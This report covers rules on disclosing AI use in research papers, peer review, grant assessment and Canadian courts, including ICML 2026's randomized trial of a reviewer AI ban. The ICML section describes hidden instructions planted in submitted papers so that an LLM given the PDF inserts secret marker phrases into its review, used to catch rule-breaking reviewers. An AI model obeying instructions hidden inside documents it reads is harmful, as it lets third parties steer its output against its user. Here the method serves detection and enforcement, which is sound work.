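The CS study also found that authors mostly disclose the uses that readers care least about. In the study, 109 computer scientists rated how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 tasks, from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while code scored 2.96 and polishing prose scored below 2.5. Among the ICLR 2026 papers with a statement, 96.5% disclosed polishing and 2.1% disclosed generating synthetic data. Polishing is surely more common, but it is also safer to admit.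 Although 71% of the computer scientists expected authors to take responsibility for the AI's work in the statement, authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements.

### Why authors stay silent

In September 2026, OUP published a survey of more than 2,600 researchers. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that 74% were unclear about what they should disclose, and 44% worried that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. One respondent wrote, "I tend to make sure my AI use is undetectable", and gave uncertainty about what to disclose as the reason.

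Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. In the survey, only 36% kept a record of their AI use during research. An author who has worked on a paper for a year, with several colleagues and several tools, may be unable to reconstruct who used which tool for what. The survey's analysts called one group of researchers "carefree casuals", who are less likely to keep records and more common late in their careers. Another group, the "frustrated trailblazers", have gained the most from AI and worry the most about the paperwork of disclosing it.

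He and Bu offer similar explanations and describe authors who don't disclose AI use as cautious. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville disagrees. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn compares not disclosing AI use to hiding a conflict of interest and says, "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary, and to retract papers with clearly improper AI use more quickly.

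Glynn's description fits an author who reads the question, understands it and answers no. It is too harsh for the 40% whose journal, as far as they remember, never asked. It is also hard to apply to the cases Matsubara worries about, in which authors suspect that either answer could count against them. A reviewer might mark down a polished manuscript for disclosing AI use, but might also wonder why a clumsy one was written without it.

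Neither confusion nor fear seems to fully explain why authors don't disclose AI use. The JAMA and BMJ forms include a direct question, which should have solved most of the problem if authors were only confused, yet most AI use still appears to go unreported. Fear alone should have led machine learning researchers to hide their AI use too. A plausible explanation is that authors disclose when they think everyone else does. Disclosure in an ICLR 2027 paper doesn't make its authors look unusual to reviewers, whereas a doctor who ticks the box at a medical journal is among the 3% to 6% who do.

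### New rules in late 2026

Publishers have mostly responded by explaining their rules more clearly. The JAMA Network updated its guidance in August 2026 with a table of permitted and forbidden uses. According to RheumNow, disclosure must be specific and must appear in the acknowledgements. The guidance also makes authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether AI or a person produced it, according to NISO (2026), an information standards body. This certification rule also covers authors who disclose nothing.

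OUP and Springer Nature announced new policies on 10 September. OUP now expects book and article authors to disclose any "significant" use of AI and to check what it produces. Authors must decide what counts as significant, though three quarters of the same authors didn't know what to disclose. *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* describes a policy that grades uses by risk, as discussed earlier, and still forbids having AI generate a paper's conclusions. According to De Bie, Springer has also told the editors of one mathematics journal that AI statements will become mandatory for all new submissions by the end of the year. PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial on 2 December to clarify its updated rules on AI use and disclosure.

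A task-by-task list would leave less to the author's judgment. The CS study proposes making disclosure mandatory for the tasks its respondents rated 3.5 or higher, recommended for the middle group and optional for polishing and formatting. Authors would fill in a template that also lists which of the mandatory-disclosure tasks they did without AI. The study suggests hiding statements about language help from reviewers, because they can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. It also notes that a statement made at submission can serve as evidence for honest authors if a detector later flags their paper for a use they had already declared.

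### Enforcing an author rule

ICLR 2026 had one of the stricter rules. In late 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject, without review, papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. Detection software helped identify suspicious papers, but because it could produce false positives, the organizers promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

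With that safeguard, the conference was in practice enforcing accuracy rather than disclosure. An author who secretly had an LLM write the whole paper and then checked every reference would leave no concrete evidence of that kind. An author who left in invented references would be penalized even after full disclosure, since ICLR treats them as an ethics violation either way. The threat of punishment may still have encouraged disclosure, as 64% of submissions had a statement, but no comparable conference without such a threat is available to test this.

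SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, also required disclosure. Kretschmer, who served on its programme committee, describes the policy in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) as too vague to be useful. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were low-quality and AI-heavy, and one of those got good marks from experts who had read only its polished opening pages. Another submission came from authors who admitted they had never read it. Authors who broke the disclosure rule were rarely disciplined, and few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer concludes that conferences need a more detailed mandate, but authors who submit papers they haven't read would presumably ignore that too.

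Fiction magazines have a similar problem, and some have chosen a ban. *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine, refuses stories that AI wrote or helped to write. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, its editor, Neil Clarke, received about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks. He barred the senders from submitting again, then closed submissions to everyone until March. Clarke recognized the stories himself, declined to explain how, and considered detection software too error-prone to rely on.

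Many of the senders were unfamiliar with the genre and had read online that selling chatbot stories was easy money. The ban did little to deter them because being barred from one magazine hardly affected them, while the closure hurt genuine writers. A researcher whose name is on the paper has more to lose. The ban's effect on regular contributors is harder to judge, because Clarke probably wouldn't have noticed if an established author had asked a chatbot to rework one scene.

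## Does a ban change what peer reviewers do?

Clarke could not tell whether *Clarkesworld*'s regular contributors obeyed his ban. The organizers of ICML 2026 had better evidence about peer reviewers, because they ran a ban alongside a policy allowing limited AI use and randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to each. The ban reduced AI use, but a detector still found signs of AI in about half of the reviews written under it. The choice of rule made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted.

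### Rules for reviewers

Publishers are usually stricter with reviewers than with authors. In early 2025 most major publishers forbade reviewers to write reports with AI or use it as an aid, according to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of research on automated reviewing. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) gives the usual reasons. Uploading a manuscript to a public chatbot raises privacy and confidentiality problems, and many authors are uncomfortable with AI-written reviews.

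Medical journals disagree about whether peer reviewers may use AI. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* cites a study in which 78 of the top 100 medical journals gave guidance on AI in peer review. Of those, 59% banned it and 41% allowed it if the manuscript stayed confidential. A few publishers are more permissive. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) lets reviewers polish their reports with AI without disclosing it. The JAMA Network allows AI as a resource but requires reviewers to name the tool.

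Kim and colleagues found even greater differences among computer science conferences' rules for 2025 and 2026. CVPR and ECCV, two computer vision conferences, banned reviewers from using AI. ACM's conferences allowed it only for help with language. NeurIPS also let reviewers ask AI about background concepts. ICLR and COLM banned no particular use but required reviewers to disclose every use, even cosmetic edits.

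Experts sometimes disagree about what such a policy means. Saha and colleagues count ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allow only polishing, even though Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University is a coauthor of both papers. *Beyond Detection* (2026), an interview study, argues that such ambiguity works as a way of governing because it leaves individual reviewers to bear the risk.

### How ICML divided its reviewers

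ICML banned AI for all reviewers in 2025. Some senior researchers then told the 2026 chairs that a total ban was unrealistic, while others warned that delegating reviews to AI undermines authors' trust. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes the chairs' November 2025 survey of past reviewers. Of the 74 people who answered the version closest to the final policies, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a limited permission. Roughly 40% of respondents said losing AI help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing. The chairs decided any single rule would alienate a large part of the field, so they adopted two policies.

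Policy A is the ban, and Policy B is the limited permission described earlier. For Policy B, ICML suggested that reviewers question an LLM while reading the paper, write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and the overall verdict without it, and use it again only for polishing. Both policies require reviewers to read the whole main text and make them responsible for everything in the review.

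Authors could require the ban for their own paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to work under it. They required it for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the policy permitting AI use and 49.9% would accept either. ICML never assigned the ban to reviewers who preferred the permissive policy. It assigned the ban to about nine in ten of those who would accept either, so the ban covered 63% of all reviewers.

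The rule was hard to overlook. Each reviewer's assigned policy appeared on the reviewing website, with a reminder on every paper. The review form also required reviewers to affirm that they had complied and that they understood a breach could get their own submissions rejected.

ICML then ran two randomized comparisons. In the first, it randomly moved a tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed Policy B, 1,686 in all, to the ban, leaving 15,191 under the permission. Papers under the permission could still get reviewers under the ban. The conference's totals imply that those reviewers wrote about four in ten of the permission papers' reviews, which weakens the contrast between the two groups.

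In the other comparison, ICML randomly assigned flexible reviewers whose papers all allowed the permission, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permission. Kim and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, which removes any difference between papers. The randomized comparison is also the better test of what a ban does to a given person, because in the paper comparison the reviewers who most wanted AI could review only the permission papers.

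### The same papers got in

| Outcome, randomized papers | Ban | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

With 1,686 papers in the smaller group, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap in acceptance rates, so a half-point gap is well within what chance could produce. The comparison of people also found almost no difference, with scores for the same paper differing by 0.002 points and confidence by 0.004.

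When reviewers were allowed to use AI, reviews were about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and about 5.5% longer in the comparison of people. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a paper's reviews, also gave slightly higher ratings to reviews of papers whose reviewers could use AI, but half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful, so the area chairs may just have preferred longer reviews. Among the randomized reviewers, there was no difference in quality.

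Four of the people who wrote up the trial were the conference's programme chairs, who had designed the policies. The possible bias is less of a concern because the main result is that their new policy made little difference.

### Three measures of obedience

Identical outcomes would be uninteresting if reviewers had ignored the rules, so Kim and colleagues also measured how many obeyed.

| Measure | What it counts | Ban | Limited permission |
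|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey: any AI use | reviewers | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Anonymous survey: a forbidden use | reviewers | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed, all papers | reviews | 47.8% | 63.0% |
| Pangram: AI or mixed, randomized reviewers | reviews | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Hidden phrases in the review | reviews | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |

The survey ran in July 2026, more than two months after the decisions, and 1,311 reviewers answered it, about 7% of the total. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 reported using an LLM. Of the 425 under the permission, 155 admitted at least one forbidden use. Among those 425, 24.2% had brainstormed feedback or questions with the LLM, 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had asked it for strengths and weaknesses.

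For the second measure, the researchers ran samples of reviews through Pangram, which classified 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% for papers where AI use was permitted. The 52.2% figure includes papers whose authors had demanded the ban, and those authors may differ from others. Among only the papers that ICML moved to the ban at random, the figure is 58.8%.

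Among the randomized reviewers, who were willing to work under either rule, 64.6% of reviews showed signs of AI under the rule permitting it and 51.8% under the ban. The ban therefore cut their detectable AI use by about a fifth. The paper comparison showed a reduction of about a third, but some of that came from differences in who did the reviewing.

Under the ban, these measures differ by a factor of more than 30, partly because they count different things. The survey counts a person who used AI for one review out of five as a violator, while the other two measures count only that one review. This difference alone should have made the survey figure the highest of the three. Instead it is less than half of Pangram's, which suggests that many violators didn't answer or didn't admit using AI.

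Kim and colleagues also did not survey the reviewers ICML had caught, who were 506 of the roughly 11,300 under the ban. If all 506 were counted and the rest broke the ban at the rate the survey found, the violation rate would rise only from 22.5% to about 26%. Reviewers with ICML's top award for good reviewing were over-represented, but reweighting for that raised the 22.5% only to 23.3%. Another 124 reviewers said they weren't sure which policy they had been under, and Kim and colleagues suspect that some of them preferred not to say.

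Pangram errs in both directions. It labels most AI-polished reviews as human, as Saha and colleagues found, and it can't detect when a reviewer used an LLM only to understand the paper. A "mixed" label doesn't prove a breach either, because the ban excused inadvertent use of AI through spelling and grammar checkers. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classified only 59.0% of reviews as human-written. Either many volunteers broke the rule they had chosen, or Pangram is less accurate on reviews from 2026 than on older ones. The difference between the two groups is more reliable than either group's percentage, since errors common to both mostly cancel out.

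The hidden-phrase figure is lowest because the test can detect only reviewers who give the marked PDF to an LLM. Among reviewers who used LLMs, the most common use was polishing their own text (73.8%), which doesn't require the PDF.

Given the identical scores, it is fairly safe to conclude that this ban didn't change how reviewers scored papers, but less safe to conclude that using AI has no effect, because it is unclear how well reviewers obeyed the ban. The comparison of reviewers can rule out an effect of the policy larger than about 0.07 points on the six-point scale. But if the ban removed AI from only 13% of reviews, as Pangram's figures suggest, using AI could still move a reviewer's score by up to half a point without the trial detecting it. If the gap in use was closer to the survey's 69 percentage points, that limit is about 0.1.

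Pangram found signs of AI in 49.4% of the reviews of papers whose authors had insisted on the ban. If the ban was meant to respect their refusal, that is a poor result, whatever happened to the scores.

### The hidden phrases and the 497 rejected papers

For the hidden-instruction test described earlier, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). The instruction asked for both. The chance of drawing a particular pair is below one in ten billion. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

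The organizers controlled the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false accusation across all the reviews tested. For the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, it was 1 in 10,000.

In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues had tested the method on 38,050 human-written reviews from ICLR 2021 and 2024 and got no false positives. It also held up when they had a second LLM paraphrase the review, asked an LLM to look for hidden instructions, or cut off the paper's last page. The ICML chairs thought their own version might catch only the most careless violators. Most leading LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but the technique was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period.

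ICML still found 795 reviews, by 506 people, that broke its ban on AI use, and deleted them. For 51 of those people, it had flagged more than half of their reviews, so it deleted the rest and dropped them as reviewers. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors nominated to review in exchange for having their own submissions reviewed. ICML rejected the 497 submissions connected to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no such submission under review, so ICML rejected no papers because of them.

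Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had already announced this penalty in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. It is severe and also falls on coauthors who may have known nothing about the review. The deletions created work for area chairs, some of whom had to find new reviewers.

Going by the survey, about 2,900 reviewers broke the ban, and the 506 who were caught make up 17% of them. If half of all reviewers broke it, which would be closer to Pangram's results, the detection rate was about 9%. Both rates are well below the 50% that the ban needed in the earlier worked example. However, ICML's penalty is heavier than the one in that example, and reviewers may have overestimated their risk of being caught.

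### Why reviewers obeyed, and why they didn't

Fear of punishment probably wasn't the main reason reviewers obeyed the policy. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Some, including some who mentioned the policy, wanted to keep their judgment independent (22.2%), distrusted what LLMs write about papers (21.5%) or didn't need the help (12.2%). Many of the 38.3% who didn't mention the policy would presumably have done without AI under any rule.

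Most reviewers under the ban had either asked for it or agreed to it, which seriously limits what the trial can show about bans in general. The 5,711 reviewers who preferred the permissive policy never had to work under the ban, and they have the most to gain from breaking it. A conference that bans AI for everybody, as ICML did in 2025, would have to restrain them too. When the chairs surveyed people who preferred the permissive policy about whether they would comply with a ban, the answers suggested that violations would be neither negligible nor rampant, though the chairs advised taking that with "a giant grain of salt".

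Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline uses mostly blamed workload, time pressure and uncertainty about which uses were acceptable. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of reviews and relied on the LLM more than they had intended. One reported being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." The pressure is real, since submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

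Uncertainty about what is allowed is mostly a problem under Policy B, which permits limited LLM use. Among reviewers under that policy, 40.7% had used an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness and 22.8% to expand their notes into full text, and the policy doesn't mention either use. Checking a proof could count as understanding the paper, which the policy allows, or as critique, which it forbids.

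Without a rule, people can still be unsure what is allowed. ICML gave its area chairs no guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 46.9% had used one, mostly to polish their writing or combine the reviews into a summary. Of the non-users who gave a reason, 30.5% cited policy. Some of them didn't know whether they were allowed to use an LLM, so the lack of guidance deterred them as a rule against it would have.

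### Ban everything, or stop pretending?

Many respondents thought no rule about LLMs could really be enforced. Some praised the hidden phrases but considered them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can get around them. Kim and colleagues asked whether people's preferred policy would change if reviewers didn't fully comply with it. Only 29 of the 723 who wrote an answer said it would, and their preferences would change in opposite directions.

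Some of them concluded that only a complete ban is defensible, because if a conference can't enforce the difference between polishing and judging, the permitted uses will gradually expand until the LLM is doing the review. The survey gives this some support. Among reviewers who were allowed some LLM use, 36.5% admitted to a forbidden use, nearly all of it close to the core work of reviewing. Among those under the ban, only 22.5% admitted to using an LLM for anything. Part of the difference must come from self-selection, since the keenest LLM users chose the policy that allowed some use. Reviewers under the ban also had more reason to hide what they did.

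Breaches of a ban are also easier to prove. Under the ban, a hidden phrase in a review was enough to reject a paper. About 2.9% of reviews written under the rule permitting some AI use also contained the phrases, but ICML took no action because those reviewers were allowed to upload the paper and polish their text with AI. When the chairs wrote the policy, they acknowledged that allowing polishing would prevent them from using certain detection tools.

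Others concluded the opposite, that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors." This view also has some merit. Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 76.3% said it saved them time. Those who obeyed the ban gave up that benefit, while more than 80% of those who broke it were never caught. On this view, a conference should allow broad use and judge the reviews. ICML already did part of this by holding reviewers responsible for invented content and poor work under both policies.

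Because decisions were the same under the ban and the permission, they show neither a measurable benefit nor a measurable harm from the ban. The remaining question is mostly about consent. About 29% of papers came from authors who didn't want an LLM involved, and under the ban they received somewhat fewer AI-assisted reviews than they otherwise would have. A conference has to decide whether that's worth the rejected papers and the extra hours. It may be for authors who feel strongly, and letting them choose seems better than imposing either rule on everyone.

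Respondents also suggested addressing the causes by assigning fewer papers to each reviewer and providing an official LLM that logs how reviewers use it. NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment in which volunteers review without help, with an LLM they can use freely, or with a structured one.

### A ban at cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned its reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran an AI-text detector on 29,544 reviewer comments sent to its 10 journals from 2021 to 2024. The number flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban began, then started rising again. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 comments, or 4.8% of that year's total, an average of 87 a quarter.

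The researchers describe the first drop as more than 50%, but 46 to 34 is a fall of about a quarter. With numbers that small, chance could explain the drop. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether AI use would have grown faster without the ban. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) reports that many people in the audience doubted the detector when Evanko presented the results. False positives are probably not the main problem, though, since the detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT.

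The AACR figures and ICML's results together suggest that a weakly enforced ban reduces AI use temporarily or partly but doesn't stop it from growing.

### Would disclosure work better for reviewers?

The ICML trial compared a ban on AI use with a policy that allowed limited use. Neither policy required reviewers to say how they had used AI, so the trial can't show what a disclosure requirement would do. Kim and colleagues recommend trying a form on which reviewers would record their LLM use, and they want conferences to make disclosure free of stigma.

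When journals ask reviewers whether they used AI, almost none say they did. Perlis and colleagues found that *JAMA Network Open* had the highest rate of declared AI use among reviewers of any JAMA Network journal, at 0.9%. The rate was higher among reviewers from the UK, at 2.7%. Authors at the same journals declared AI use in 2.7% of manuscripts. Reviewers may have been reluctant to declare AI use because the journals' guidance forbids uploading a manuscript to an AI tool, so some would have had to admit breaking that rule.

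ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose any LLM use, and many used LLMs. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, analysed the conference's public reviews after a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis. According to *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), Pangram judged about 21% of the reviews to be fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. These figures don't separate reviewers who disclosed their use from those who hid it.

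Saha and colleagues caution that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement. Pangram classified 3.1% of polished reviews as AI-generated, so polishing would explain only about three of the 21 percentage points even if every ICLR reviewer had done it. Reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's own notes could explain much more, since Pangram classifies nearly all of those as AI-generated. Whether they should count as AI-generated depends partly on the definition.

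PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints, requires reviewers to disclose AI use. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, reports that some reviews appear to be AI-written without any disclosure, while other reviewers disclose their AI use properly but publish several reviews in quick succession. The disclosure rule doesn't prevent this rapid reviewing, because those reviewers are complying with it. PREreview, which is rewriting its policy, expects people to write the reviews and wants to make AI use visible without punishing anyone for it.

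### Bans in grant review

Research funders were among the first to ban AI for reviewers, mainly to protect confidentiality. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, forbids its reviewers from using LLMs to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* explains that doing so would violate reviewers' duty to keep applications secret.

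The Australian Research Council (ARC) banned assessors from using generative AI soon after complaints about their feedback. Times Higher Education's *Grant assessors accused of using ChatGPT to write feedback* (2023) reports that some feedback merely repeated applicants' proposals, and that one assessor had reportedly left in "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. According to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could "compromise integrity"*, the ARC removes an assessment if it suspects AI use, and can impose penalties on top of any from the assessor's employer. It only advises applicants to be cautious with AI.

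The European Research Council (ERC) has a more detailed rule, which is closer to a limited permission than to a ban. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) prohibits reviewers from delegating the evaluation and requires them to keep the proposal confidential. These requirements apply separately, so a reviewer who keeps the proposal confidential by running an LLM on her own computer still may not ask it to summarize the proposal, because understanding the proposal is her job. She may use an online tool to polish or translate her review if she gives it no part of the proposal and no personal information.

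The ERC also addresses the case that ICML left open, in which a reviewer writes bullet points and asks an LLM to turn them into paragraphs. It accepts this if the tool is local and secure and adds no new judgments, but it prefers to receive the bullet points. Reviewers who can submit bullet points have one less reason to use AI, and this doesn't depend on a detector.

No funder seems to have published a figure for how many of its reviewers comply. The Australian complaints show that some reviewers used AI carelessly before there was a clear ban, but they don't cover what happened afterwards. Grant reviews are also harder to study than conference reviews. Anyone could run a detector on ICLR's reviews because the conference publishes them, whereas an applicant normally sees only the comments on her own proposal. Funders could hide phrases in proposals, as ICML did in papers, and Rao and colleagues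 suggest their method for this. It would catch a reviewer who pasted in a chatbot's verdict, but not one who read an AI summary instead of the proposal and then wrote the review herself, which the ERC forbids.

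## Do lawyers declare AI use when courts ask?

Courts that ask lawyers to declare AI use have done no better than journals. The Federal Court of Canada introduced a disclosure rule in December 2023, and in 2024 it received three or four declarations among almost 28,000 filings. Other courts require lawyers to vouch for their citations instead. That suits the problem better, because anyone can look up a case, while a funder can't easily tell whether a grant reviewer read the proposal or only an AI summary of it. However, no court seems to have shown that its rule reduces false citations.

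### Invented cases

The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. His lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and they stood by the cases after the court questioned them. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel could punish the lawyers without a rule about AI because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already required anyone who signs a filing to reasonably check that its legal arguments have a basis.

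Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in *Mata*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected or confirmed cases.

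The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for about the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may reflect the time it takes to find cases. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, about a third more than the database held at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the latest quarters will probably grow too.

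Even a complete list would include only cases in which a judge noticed a false citation and wrote about it. Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many, all things considered. Nearly all young lawyers now use AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

### What the Federal Court asks for

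The Federal Court handles mostly immigration cases, in which people challenge government decisions such as a refused refugee claim. Its first notice, on 20 December 2023, covered anyone who had "used AI to create or generate new content" for a filing, Law360 Canada's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* reports. They had to say so in the document's first paragraph. The Canadian Bar Association had wanted a longer consultation. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, technology lawyer Barry Sookman wrote that he saw no cogent reason for a declaration if a person had properly verified the content.

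The court revised its notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, on 7 May 2024. The revised notice includes a sample declaration, "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document", followed by the numbers of the paragraphs concerned. The court also promised that a declaration would not, in itself, lead it to draw an adverse inference. The duty to declare applies when AI's role resembles that of a co-author.

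Justice Alan Diner explained the boundary in a video when he chaired the court's technology committee. He is now the court's chief justice. The table combines the examples in the notice with his, which Schmitz (2024) describes in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*.

| Use of AI | Declaration needed? |
|---|---|
| Pasting a chatbot's text into a submission | yes |
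| Asking a chatbot for the leading cases, then checking that they exist | yes |
| Pasting in parts of its assessment of the other side's argument | yes |
| Translating a decision, beyond minor touch-ups | yes |
| Getting suggestions, then making the changes by hand | no |
| Checking grammar and spelling | no |
| Using legal research software that doesn't generate content | no |

Diner suggested that people ask whether AI is doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. This test is sensible, but it covers more than the notice does. A lawyer might well have asked a junior colleague to critique a draft, but the notice exempts an AI critique if the lawyer then makes the changes by hand.

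The exemption for research software is also getting harder to apply because many legal research products now generate answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading tools that draw on real legal sources.

### Three or four declarations

By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French. Paul Crampton, then chief justice, later put the year's total at "only three or four", according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. That is about one in 7,000 of the 28,000 filings. These filings are probably new cases, since more than 24,000 concerned immigration and Diner used a similar figure for cases. Each case can involve several documents, so the rate per document would be lower.

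Nobody knows how many filings should have carried a declaration. Crampton told Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. That is weak evidence about court documents, because a lawyer who uses a chatbot only for emails would raise a hand too. But even if AI had generated text in just 1% of the filings, 280 should have had a declaration, and the four declarations filed would mean a compliance rate of 1.4%.

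Crampton suggested that lawyers weren't using AI, didn't know about the notice, or were ignoring it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because only people who used AI have to declare it, so a document without a declaration looks the same in all three cases. ICLR 2027 made a section on AI use mandatory, and every sampled paper answered the question. The Federal Court could ask every filer whether they used AI, which would at least rule out ignorance of the notice.

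The court first tried explaining, in videos it posted on 1 November 2024. Diner's had just over 400 views a few days later. In guidelines of 20 June 2025, the court warned that failing to declare could lead to an award of costs, as Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reports. In October 2025, days before he retired, Crampton called it "disconcerting" that so few lawyers were declaring AI use. The court doesn't seem to have published a count since.

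Other tribunals have copied the approach anyway. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides refugee claims, introduced a declaration rule on 7 September 2026. Its notice, *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings* (2026), exempts AI help with spelling, grammar or formatting that doesn't materially change the wording, but requires people to disclose any use of AI for translation or transcription.

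### *Hussein* and the price of silence

The best-known breach is *Hussein v. Canada*, an immigration case in which the court couldn't find several cases the family's lawyer had cited. The lawyer admitted using AI only after the court had issued four directions (short instructions to the parties). McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court* explains that he had relied on Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, without checking its output.

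On 24 June 2025, the Federal Court (2025) ordered him to pay $100 personally. Associate Judge Catharine Moore took into account his apology and the fact that he had worked on the case for free. She wrote that "the real issue is not the use of generative artificial intelligence" but his failure to declare it. She described the rule as covering "any use" of generative AI, which is broader than the notice, so lawyers could presumably misread the rule too.

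Munchang Choi, who represented himself in a dispute with his former employer, Lloyd's Register, admitted using AI but did not declare it, the Federal Court noted in July 2025. He knew about the court's notice from an earlier ruling. The court removed his motion documents from the file and ordered him to pay $500, according to Schofield (2025), in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute*. Choi had already been warned, but he still paid five times as much as a lawyer, who was professionally expected to know the rule.

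Penalties have since grown. In March 2026 the Federal Court ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organization and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, which cover more of the other side's legal bill than usual. *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing* (Singh, 2026) reports that the organization also lost its motion. Alberta's Court of Appeal had already ordered a lawyer to pay $17,550 himself, the largest such award Practice Source had seen, according to its article *Lawyer in Canada Faces Costs Award of $CN17,550.00 for relying on AI*. Another lawyer, working as a contractor, had used AI to draft the written argument in that case, according to Law360 Canada's *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts*.

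All four cases came to light through citations to nonexistent cases. As at ICLR, the court in practice punishes false references and treats the missing declaration as an aggravating factor. Heavier penalties therefore do little to make careful users declare AI use.

### Does a declaration invite extra checking?

The court has promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, but the rule is meant to make other people check declared work more closely. Crampton told CBA National that the other side might then examine each citation much more carefully, instead of assuming that a case exists because a lawyer cited it. Diner said he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

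Whether lawyers declare AI use when courts ask is unknown, because three or four declarations are too few to study. *Hussein* isn't encouraging, since the government's lawyers never responded to the court's four directions. Moore criticized their silence and thought they should have told the court if they had noticed the invented cases.

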